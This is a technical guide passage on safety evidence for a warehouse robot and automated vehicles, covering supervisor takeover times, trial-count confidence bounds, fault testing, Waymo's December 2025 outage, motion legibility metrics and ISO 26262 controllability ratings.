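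The supervisor is much more useful when there is time to think, as with the incompatible chemicals. Someone may phone to report oil in aisle 7, or a robot may have stopped after a bump, and the supervisor has to decide whether it is safe to move. In these situations the robot is standing still or far from the hazard, so four seconds of thought do no harm. The safety case can rely on the supervisor to handle them if tests show that supervisors make the right decisions, but it still has to explain what happens while the robot waits.

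### What driving studies show about takeover times

Most measurements of how fast people regain control come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times, for different experimental conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

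Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies to find out what made drivers react faster or slower. The last column shows what each difference would mean for a robot moving at 2 m/s if supervisors reacted as drivers do.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower | 2.7 m more |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 s slower | 0.6 m more |
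| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | 2.0 m less |
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | 1.35 s slower | 2.7 m more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster | 2.8 m less |

The result for sound and vibration comes from only a few studies, but its direction is believable because a person looking elsewhere won't see a warning light. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

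Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, but that doesn't show they needed that long. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Until that is done, an assessor can't use a long average to judge how quickly people can take over in an emergency, or a short one to predict how quickly they will when nothing seems urgent.

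The averages are also unsuitable for safety planning. Martens and Zhang point out in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), that individual times could be much longer than these means and that collisions are the outliers. Conditions with slower averages also tended to have more widely spread times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A warehouse that adds 2.72 seconds to its time budget would plan for the average condition and leave out the slow responses that lead to accidents. It should measure how long its own supervisors take and use a time that nearly all of them meet, such as the 99th percentile.

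Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where drivers face no risk of injury, and only five used a real car. The driving results may well be optimistic for remote supervisors, who can't feel the vehicle move or look over their shoulders.

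### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. When such a system is about to reach its limits, it must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. The manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the demand, except in cases such as a severe failure.

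Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. It is also consistent with two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. According to one, less than seven seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten is adequate. But a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and the grace period is safe only if the system can still drive for that long. Testers therefore need to check how the system drives during those ten seconds as well as how the driver responds.

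When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to demand a takeover early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. The same rule would suit the warehouse robot when it approaches the edge of its operational design domain. If the supervisor gets ten seconds to respond and the robot then needs one metre to brake, the robot should send its request at least 21 metres before the boundary, or slow down first.

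Monkhouse analyses the transfer of control in such a system separately from the car's target path and target speed. This is worth copying because a handover can fail even when the steering and brakes work properly. For example, the driver may believe the car is still driving after it has handed over control.

### How many trials a claim needs

If the supervisor stops the robot in time in all 20 trials, the observed success rate is 100%. But a system that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 trials about 12% of the time.

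The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% lower bound. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

At any lower success rate, a clean run would be even less likely than one in twenty.

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
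|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

If a person successfully stops or takes over the system in all 100 trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After a run with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A team can still support its target success rate after one failure, but it needs more trials in total. Supporting a rate of at least 90% takes 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one, and supporting 99% takes 299 or 473.

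The calculation is simple, and it is easy to misuse.

- The trials may not be independent. Ten supervisors who each do 30 trials produce 300 results. But if each supervisor either always succeeds or always fails, the team has really learned only ten things, and the bound is 74%, not 99%.

- The trials may not represent real use. A supervisor who knows that an alarm is coming is faster than one who is answering an email. The driving studies suggest that even one earlier takeover makes a large difference, so a supervisor's twentieth trial in an afternoon says little about the first alarm in a quiet month.

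- Someone may restart the count after a failure. At a true success rate of 90%, about one batch of 20 in eight is clean by luck. A team that keeps running batches will eventually get one, so it has to report all of them. Restarting is legitimate after a repair that removed the cause of the failure, but then the earlier successes don't count either.

- The definition of success may change. A stop that takes 1.6 seconds is a failure if the claim is 1.5, and the team has to settle such cases before the first trial.

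- The robot may change. New software for braking, video or the supervisor's console can invalidate old results, so each update needs at least a judgement about which tests to repeat.

Running 299 trials with people is expensive, so one option is to test the stages separately. A script can send thousands of stop commands overnight and time the link and the brakes, which leaves the sessions with supervisors for the human stages. If the link, the brakes and the supervisor each fail at most 1% of the time, the whole intervention could fail up to 3% of the time, because the failure rates add up. Each of the three limits also has its own chance of being wrong, so each stage needs 408 trials without a failure, instead of 299, to give 95% confidence that all three limits hold.

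### Faults to build into the tests

Each bound applies only to the conditions in the trials. Three hundred stops over a good connection don't show how reliably the system stops over a bad one, so testers need to run separate trials for the faults.

A robot that moves at two metres per second and stops after half a second of radio silence travels one metre before the timer runs out and another while braking. Testers should cut the connection completely, and then in each direction separately, because when only the commands fail to get through, the supervisor still has a live picture and no reason to suspect a fault. They should also try a connection that repeatedly drops out for 0.4 seconds. These dropouts are too short to trip the timer, but they can delay a stop command while the robot travels up to 0.8 metres.

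To test how supervisors handle a wrong or outdated display, testers can freeze the video while the robot is moving, or make the console show "stopped" when the robot isn't, and record how long the supervisor takes to notice. People lose track of a machine's state even when the display is correct. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite research in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on. A clock showing the age of the picture is a simple precaution against frozen video.

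If three robots raise an alarm at the same time and the supervisor needs four seconds for each, the supervisor gets to the last robot eight seconds later than if it had been the only one. If that robot keeps moving, it travels 26.4 metres before it stops instead of 10.4. The test should show whether the console puts the most urgent alarm first and whether supervisors follow that order.

**Unauthorised commands.** Testers should send commands from a visitor's phone, from another robot's console, and from a supervisor whose shift has ended. They should also replay a recording of a genuine command. The robot should reject any of these that would make it move. Anyone should be able to stop the robot by pressing its emergency button, but if robots accept radio stop commands from any source, a prankster could halt the whole warehouse.

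An authorized person can give a wrong command. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office doubts this because of a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car. Testers can check whether the warehouse robot ignores a dangerous command by having a supervisor order it to drive at a dummy.

Faults can also occur together, in too many combinations to stage with real people. Shaikh and Krishnan's method can search some of these combinations by computer. They modelled the driver, vehicle and surroundings in one program, then had a model checker try every combination of the permitted values for a limited number of steps. In their example, vehicles travel in a convoy, and the driver's reaction time depends on tiredness and on how the driver gives commands. Where they had no data on how such factors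 combine, they had the checker try several possible formulas.

If the checker finds a crash, the modelled design is unsafe. If it finds none, the design is safe only within the chosen number of steps and only if people behave as the model assumes. Shaikh and Krishnan state that they don't validate their driver model. The method is therefore better for choosing which combinations to test with supervisors than for replacing those tests.

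### When many cars need help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that it had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited until someone answered.

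The first lights went out at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars remained stopped at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The slower answers were typical of a queue, in which waiting times stay short as long as requests arrive more slowly than staff can answer them, but keep growing once requests arrive faster.

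Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of a junction and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waiting for an answer, a sensible precaution for a single car in a quiet street, left these cars stationary in unsafe places. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A lost link and a rush of requests can therefore have the same cause, and a test plan that treats them as separate rare events will underestimate how often they coincide.

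Waymo's filing lists 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing in March 2026, gives the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

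More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. This percentage has no time limit, so a car that drove off after two minutes and one that blocked a junction for an hour would both count as resolved. The SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. One incident delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters found their route blocked on the way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

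Outsiders also can't easily judge whether there were enough remote staff. Waymo told Senator Markey that in early 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That ratio, about one agent for every 43 cars, would be ample if each car needed help once a day but far too low if they all needed it within ten minutes. Judging whether it is enough also requires knowing how often remote staff intervene, which none of the seven companies told Markey.

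Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The company's director of product management said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

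That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo would then need to show that its cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the power cut. That is encouraging, but some of those crossings presumably followed a confirmation, so they aren't evidence of what the cars do alone.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) reports that the commission's staff asked Waymo in May for more information on protecting riders during operational disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures for reducing disruption and its communication with riders, and the staff approved the service's expansion in August. A written procedure is useful, but a rehearsal with hundreds of simultaneous requests would be better evidence that the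 procedure works.

Testers could easily rehearse a beacon failure in the warehouse by switching off the positioning beacons that all twelve robots share, then recording how long each robot waits for the supervisor and where it stands. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds per request, the last robot would be stuck for six minutes. That is only a delay in a parking bay, but a robot stuck in front of a fire door is a hazard. The robots therefore need a fallback that moves them out of the way without the beacons, or the supervisor needs fewer robots to oversee.

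## Measuring how predictable the system is to people

When the twelve robots lose their beacons and clear the aisles by themselves, the pickers have to guess where each one is going. A picker who guesses wrong may step into a robot's path. Testers can measure how well people anticipate the robots' behaviour, but they first have to decide whose predictions matter.

### Predictable to whom

The picker needs to anticipate the robot's motion over the next few seconds. Testers can pause a trial, or a video of one, as the robot approaches a junction and ask people which way it will turn. They should record the share of correct answers and how long before the turn people first answer correctly. The calculation for stop trials also works here, so if 59 out of 59 pickers name the right turn at least two seconds ahead, the lower bound on the success rate is 95%. Testers should report newcomers' results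 separately, because people who have worked beside the robot for months will probably do better.

The supervisor needs to anticipate whether the robot will succeed, for instance whether it will get a box onto the top shelf or drop it. Before each attempt, testers can ask the supervisor for the probability of success. They can then calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)². The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. If the robot succeeds nine times out of ten, a supervisor who always answers "90%" scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular attempt. A supervisor who recognises half of the failures in advance, and gives those attempts a 20% chance of success and all others 95%, scores about 0.05.

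An engineer who repeats a test needs to know whether the result will be the same. To measure this, the engineer can run the test many times from identical starts and calculate the spread of the results, such as the standard deviation of the stopping distance over 30 runs. If the robot chooses between routes, the measure could be the share of runs in which it takes its most common route.

These measures can give different results. Suppose the robot always turns into aisle 4 when its box weighs more than 20 kg. The engineer sees the same result every time, but a picker who doesn't know the weight can't predict which way the robot will go. If the robot's stopping distance varies by 10 cm, the engineer has a problem to investigate, but the picker probably won't notice.

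### Predictable motion and legible motion

People watching a robot may need to anticipate its motion or its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal. They call it legible if she can infer the goal quickly and confidently while the robot is still moving.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares legible and predictable robot motion to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page. In a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what their friends would expect to find there.

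The mathematics starts from a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable one:

predictability = exp(−C)

Legibility depends on how strongly the observer believes in the true goal at each moment t:

legibility = ∫ P(goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal soon. The probability comes from Bayes' rule:

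P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more likely when the path so far would be an efficient way to start a journey there.

Suppose two packing stations stand 10 metres ahead of the warehouse robot, one a metre to the left of its centre line and the other a metre to the right. The robot is going to the left one. A picker initially thinks the two destinations are equally likely, and each metre of path has a cost of 5 units. To simplify the calculation, only the most efficient way of finishing each journey counts.

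| | Direct path | Path that bends left |
|---|---|---|
| Position after 4 m of forward travel | 0.4 m left of centre | 1.5 m left of centre |
| Extra length if the goal is the left station | 0 m | 0.24 m |
| Extra length if the goal is the right station | 0.13 m | 0.72 m |
| Picker's belief in the left station | 66% | 92% |

Swinging wide makes the robot's goal much clearer and adds 24 cm to its path. But a picker who already knew the goal would have expected the direct path, and the bent path's predictability score is only about 30% of the direct path's. Clarity and predictability conflict here because an efficient start towards one station is also a fairly efficient start towards the other, so the robot can only remove the ambiguity by moving inefficiently.

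The most predictable motion is also the most legible when the efficient path fits only one goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor, where a robot that drives straight towards one end can't be on its way to the other.

A more legible path can be less safe as well as longer. Dragan and Srinivasa show a case in which the more legible path passes much closer to an obstacle, because the robot has to move to that side to make its goal clear. This might be acceptable if the obstacle were a shelf, but if it were a second picker, the designers would have made the robot easier for one person to understand by reducing another's safety margin. A planner that aims for legibility therefore still has to obey the limits on separation and braking.

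### The experiments with observers

To test whether people's judgements match the formulas, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. They made two videos for each of three characters: a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out so that viewers couldn't use the eyes as a clue. In each video, the character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. One movement had the higher predictability score and the other had the higher legibility score. The researchers slowed the videos down and kept the timing and finger movements the same in HERB's two reaches.

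To measure predictability, researchers told participants the character's goal, asked them to imagine and draw the movement they expected, and then showed them a video. Participants rated how well the video matched their expectation on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure legibility, the researchers asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. Correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored zero.

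The movements designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on average for matching people's expectations. The legible movements scored 6.75 for early, correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the others and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The type of movement accounted for about 2% of the variation in each case.

The predictability result held clearly for the dot but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa say it also held for the human, but they report a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. HERB's legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. In a follow-up, five people without technical training each imagined a different movement for HERB. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a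 time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

The most useful finding for a safety assessor is probably that people who have never worked with a robot may not share any expectation of how it will move. The formulas need a cost function that represents such an expectation. Training might help. Dragan and Srinivasa cite preliminary results in which familiarity improved people's predictions, but with severe limits when the robot moved in less natural ways. For the warehouse, this means testing the actual robot with the pickers who will work beside it, since a good score from the formula may only mean that the designers guessed wrongly what the pickers expect.

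A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate its path. Across 297 usable responses to seven paths of the dot, legibility rose as the path bent further from the direct one, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate bend, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. A warehouse robot that swings too wide might similarly appear to have broken down.

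In later studies, people worked with a robot instead of watching one. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a shared physical task and increased people's trust and comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), in its review of this research, reports that people preferred legible motion to motion that was only predictable. A safety case, however, needs data on whether people moved out of the way in time, which measures of preference and comfort don't provide.

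### What studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Most early studies had people watch a robot without having to react to it. Goyal and colleagues instead had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Each person encountered the robot running five versions of its control software. One made the robot's destination clear, one signalled a passing side chosen at random beforehand, and two adapted the side to what the person seemed to be doing. The fifth only avoided collisions.

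People sped up and slowed down less when the robot signalled a passing side than when it signalled its destination. They rated the two adaptive versions as the most competent, at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the destination version. The destination is obvious in a hallway, and some participants complained that the destination version "ignored my location". It is also more useful for the pickers to know which side a robot will pass them on than which station it is going to.

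However, people's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between the versions. Smoother walking is therefore good evidence that people coordinated better with the robot, but only indirect evidence that they understood it. The robot moved at 0.33 m/s, a sixth of the warehouse robot's top speed, and the participants came from a university and had an average age of 22.

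Goyal and colleagues model inattention by giving differences in cost less weight. If a metre counts as 1 unit instead of 5 in the packing-station example, the picker's belief in the left station falls from 66% to 53% for the direct path and from 92% to 62% for the bent one. They also tested the effect of distraction in a second hallway study, again with 45 people. Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect the benefit. It doesn't help the picker who has her back to the robot, since she can't see its path.

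The closest recent evidence on operators comes from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems where a person steers with a joystick while the software infers the goal and helps. In a simulation with two targets close together, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked the 20 participants which target the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly in 54% of trials, hardly better than guessing. When the software chose movements that revealed its inference, they answered correctly in 96% or 99% of trials, depending on how strongly it favoured clarity.

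In a test with a real robot arm and 15 participants, the legible version reduced joystick effort by 27% but took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software has high confidence in the wrong target, but they suggest that clear motion could then make the mistake more obvious and also harder for the user to overrule. Their question about the inferred target would be easy to add to the warehouse tests, but it doesn't replace the Brier score, because a supervisor may know which box the robot has chosen and still not know whether the robot will drop it.

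Other researchers are building these properties into software that learns to generate movements. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to vary how clearly a movement reveals the robot's goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and for needing manual tuning. Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the large general-purpose models that now control many robots can move them legibly or predictably, since developers mostly train these models to complete tasks.

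A legibility score also needs to come with the name of its formula. *Through the Clutter* (2024) mentions a comparison of ten legibility frameworks, so two teams can both report "legibility" but calculate it differently.

### A monitor with four channels

Shinde and colleagues propose a way to turn such ideas into evidence for a vehicle's safety case. They define predictability as how well road users can anticipate a vehicle's near-future behaviour from its motion, its signals and the scene "before they must commit to their own response". This definition covers both of Dragan's properties, because people have to infer the vehicle's goal and then judge whether its movement fits that goal. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

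The monitor needs two models. A reference model gives the probability of different movements over a short period, typically the next three to five seconds in a city. An observer model gives the probability that a person assigns to each goal on a fixed list, such as "turn left", "turn right" and "stop". Both depend on the scene and on who is watching, since a cyclist and a truck driver may expect different things.

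**Conformity to the reference model.** The monitor first calculates how unlikely the vehicle's movement is under the reference model:

S = −log p(movement)

The size of S depends on the model, so Shinde and colleagues convert it into a probability:

Q = Pr(S of a movement drawn from the model ≥ S of the actual movement)

If Q is 0.02, only 2% of movements in the reference model are at least as unusual as this one.

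**Intent clarity.** This channel measures how much doubt about the goal remains, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

clarity = 1 − H ÷ log n

H = −Σ p log p

Here n is the number of goals on the list and p is the probability of each. The score is 1 when the observer is certain and 0 when every goal is equally likely.

Suppose a picker thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot will turn left. If the list has four goals and she gives the other three a 10% chance each, H is 0.94. Dividing by log 4, which is 1.39, gives 0.68, so the clarity is 0.32. If the only other goal is "turn right", with a 30% chance, H is 0.61 and log 2 is 0.69, so the clarity is 0.12. She is equally confident about the left turn in both cases, but the clarity is nearly three times as high in the first.

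A team could raise the clarity score without changing the robot. If it adds two goals that nobody thinks possible to the second list, H stays at 0.61 but log n doubles, so clarity rises from 0.12 to 0.56. Shinde and colleagues therefore require teams to declare the list and keep it fixed for each type of scenario. An assessor should also ask who chose the goals.

Another weakness of the score is that it doesn't depend on whether the observer is right. If there are two goals and she is 95% sure of a left turn, the clarity is 0.71 even if the robot turns right.

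The accompanying timing rule does use the true goal. Let t₁ be the first moment at which the observer's belief in it reaches a chosen threshold, t₂ the moment by which she must commit to a response, and r the time she needs to respond. The vehicle passes if:

t₁ ≤ t₂ − r

Suppose the robot's intent becomes clear 1.8 seconds after it comes into view, and the picker has to commit at 3.0 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond. The intent must then be clear by 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 seconds, so it becomes clear 0.3 seconds too late. The designers could make the robot reveal the turn earlier, or slow it down so that the picker can decide later.

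This rule is more useful for safety than an average over the whole movement, because a path can have a good average and still become clear too late for the person at the corner. However, the rule uses only the first time the belief reaches the threshold. A robot that seems to turn left, hesitates and then turns left after all could pass at the first hint, so testers should also check that the belief stays high.

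**Agreement between signals and motion.** For a lane change, the monitor records the number of conflicts, such as indicating left and moving right, along with the lead time:

lead time = time the movement starts − time the signal starts

If the warehouse robot's indicator comes on at 2.0 seconds and the robot starts to turn at 3.2 seconds, the lead time is 1.2 seconds. A negative lead time means the robot started to turn before it signalled.

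**Unexplained abrupt movement.** Jerk is how quickly acceleration changes, and people experience it as a jolt. The monitor counts the moments at which jerk exceeds a limit without an explanation:

count = number of moments t at which |jerk(t)| > limit and there is no explanation

The measure counts hard braking on an empty road but not hard braking for a pedestrian who steps out. The count depends on the monitor's sampling rate, since a half-second jolt counts 25 times at 50 samples per second and five times at ten. Shinde and colleagues also accept an explanation that only the vehicle can detect, such as a pedestrian hidden from everyone else. The vehicle is right to brake in that case, but the cyclist behind it is as surprised as if the road were empty.

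Each channel then gets a class from P0 to P3, based on limits the team has set for the particular setting and observers. The overall class is the worst of the four.

| Class | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| P0 | All four channels stay within their limits |
| P1 | The channels usually stay within their limits, and the exceptions are isolated and explained |
| P2 | At least one channel fails in identifiable conditions or for an identifiable group of people |
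| P3 | One channel fails systematically, or several fail at the same time |

If trained pickers can anticipate the warehouse robot's turns but visitors can't, the robot belongs in P2 for any area that visitors enter. Shinde and colleagues require the safety case to include the four channel results as well as the class, which is sensible because the remedies differ. A late indicator may need only a small software change, while ambiguous motion may need a new planner. Shinde and colleagues also combine the class with a rating of the vehicle's fallback when they analyse hazards.

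### Objections to the monitor

Human driving is a doubtful standard for safety because many drivers go too fast or follow too closely, and a reference model built from recordings of them includes those habits. Shinde and colleagues reply that the reference is only evidence about what people expect. A departure from it isn't automatically unsafe, but the team developing the system has to explain it.

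That works well for occasional departures but less well for constant ones. Suppose the reference comes from forklift drivers who rarely slow down at blind corners, while the warehouse robot always does. The robot's conformity could then be poor at every corner, which would put it in P3 because it drives more safely than they do. The team would do better to build the reference from movements that follow the site's rules, which the proposal also allows.

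Thresholds don't transfer between settings. A truck entering roadworks and a driverless taxi at a pedestrian crossing encounter different people, who have different cues and different amounts of time. Shinde and colleagues therefore require a separate calibration for each setting, with its basis recorded, so the classes can't be used to compare products. A robot rated P1 in one warehouse isn't necessarily more predictable than one rated P2 in another.

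The most serious problem arises when developers train a system on the same measure they use to judge it. The system may learn to raise its clarity score without becoming clearer to people. It may also commit to one course early, which looks clear but is hard to abort. Shinde and colleagues allow developers to use the four channels in training, but insist that an independent monitor then evaluate how the vehicle actually moves, arguing that the evidence would otherwise be circular.

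An independent monitor will help only if its observer model is also independent. If both teams assume that people expect the shortest path, they will make the same mistake about people who expect HERB to move one joint at a time. Shinde and colleagues allow a model of observers to replace human tests provisionally, as long as the safety case states the remaining uncertainty. For the warehouse robot, testing with a few dozen pickers who had no part in its development would be a better check than a second model.

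### Whether predictability is part of controllability

Shinde and colleagues treat predictability as a component of controllability. In the introduction to TS 8200, ISO/IEC instead treat controllability as more important when a system is less predictable. They write that some characteristics of AI systems make their behaviour less predictable, which can put people at risk, and that controllability is therefore very important. They add that it can also matter for systems whose techniques don't allow full explanation or verification.

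The disagreement is mostly about what "controllability" means. Shinde and colleagues start from the meaning used for road vehicles, which is people's ability to avoid harm, and people avoid harm more easily when they can see it coming. ISO/IEC use the word to mean the ability to intervene, which doesn't depend on prediction in the same way, since a stop button works whether or not anyone foresaw the need for it.

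Even under the road-vehicle meaning, it seems better to treat predictability as a cause of controllability than as a part of it. A picker may know where the robot is going but have no room to step aside, or may have no idea where a very slow robot will turn next and still avoid it easily. A safety case can therefore cite predictability tests as evidence that pickers can get out of the way, but it still needs trials in which they do. Predictability tests don't support the claim that the supervisor can stop the robot.

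A robot can be predictable even when no one can control it. Suppose its software freezes and the motors keep driving it straight down the aisle at 1 m/s, whatever command it is sent. Anyone watching can tell where it will be in five seconds, but the supervisor can't stop or steer it, so it is out of control in ISO/IEC's sense. People may still be able to avoid it, as with the floor scrubber that had no radio.

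Suppose the robot obeys every stop command within 1.5 seconds but changes its route every few moments for reasons that nobody in the warehouse can work out. The supervisor can intervene at any time, so the robot is controllable but unpredictable. But the supervisor will often intervene late, because they can't see a dangerous turn coming and so can't start deciding what to do until the robot has already turned.

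## Rating controllability in a hazard analysis

A picker who can see a dangerous turn coming has a better chance of preventing an accident than a supervisor who can't. In a hazard analysis, engineers turn judgements like this into a controllability class, which affects how carefully they have to build the machine. Car makers have the most detailed scheme, in Part 3 of ISO 26262. It covers electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, so the warehouse robot comes under machinery standards instead. ISO lists the 2018 edition as due for revision, so some of the details below may change.

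### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts rate three things for each hazardous event.

1. Severity is how badly the event could hurt someone. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate ones, S2 severe ones that people will probably survive, and S3 injuries that may well be fatal.

2. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It runs from E0 (almost never) to E4, which covers situations that arise on almost every journey or take up more than a tenth of driving time. It has nothing to do with how often the part fails, although people new to the method often confuse the two.

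3. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. For a driver, Schildbach explains, analysts assume someone of average ability who is in a fit state and has had ordinary training.

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
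| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control, or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The percentages come from an informative annex, so they are guidance and not requirements. A sudden jump in the radio's volume is a typical C0 event.

The three ratings together determine the ASIL. QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
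|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three ratings gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If any rating is zero, the result is QM whatever the total.

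### One brake failure, three ratings

Suppose a car's normal brakes fail completely while it is travelling at 80 km/h, 150 metres behind a stationary queue. A collision at that speed could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Drivers have to slow down for traffic on almost every journey, so the exposure is E4.

The electric parking brake still works and can slow the car at 3 m/s². At that rate, the car needs about 82 metres to stop, which leaves 68 metres, or roughly three seconds, for the driver to realise what has happened and pull the switch. The controllability rating therefore depends on how many drivers would do so within three seconds.

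| Analyst's estimate | Class | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% of drivers | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| 95% of drivers | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| 60% of drivers | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

All three rows have the same car, road and fault. C3 looks right here because many drivers would probably spend the three seconds pumping a brake pedal that doesn't work. ISO 26262 also gives failed brakes as an example of C3.

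Schildbach gives the permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 per billion hours at ASIL C or B. An analyst who moves the event from C3 to C2, and so from ASIL D to C, therefore allows the hardware to fail dangerously ten times as often. The move may still make no difference, because each safety requirement takes the highest ASIL of the safety goals it is derived from. If another event involving the same brakes remains at D, the brakes still have to meet D.

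### The test with 20 drivers

Analysts can support a C2 rating with a small experiment, using a method that ISO 26262 takes from a European code of practice for driver assistance systems. They stage the failure on a test track or in a simulator, with drivers who don't expect it. They decide beforehand what counts as success, such as stopping short of a foam car. If 20 drivers produce valid results in a scenario and all succeed, this counts as evidence for C2 under the standard.

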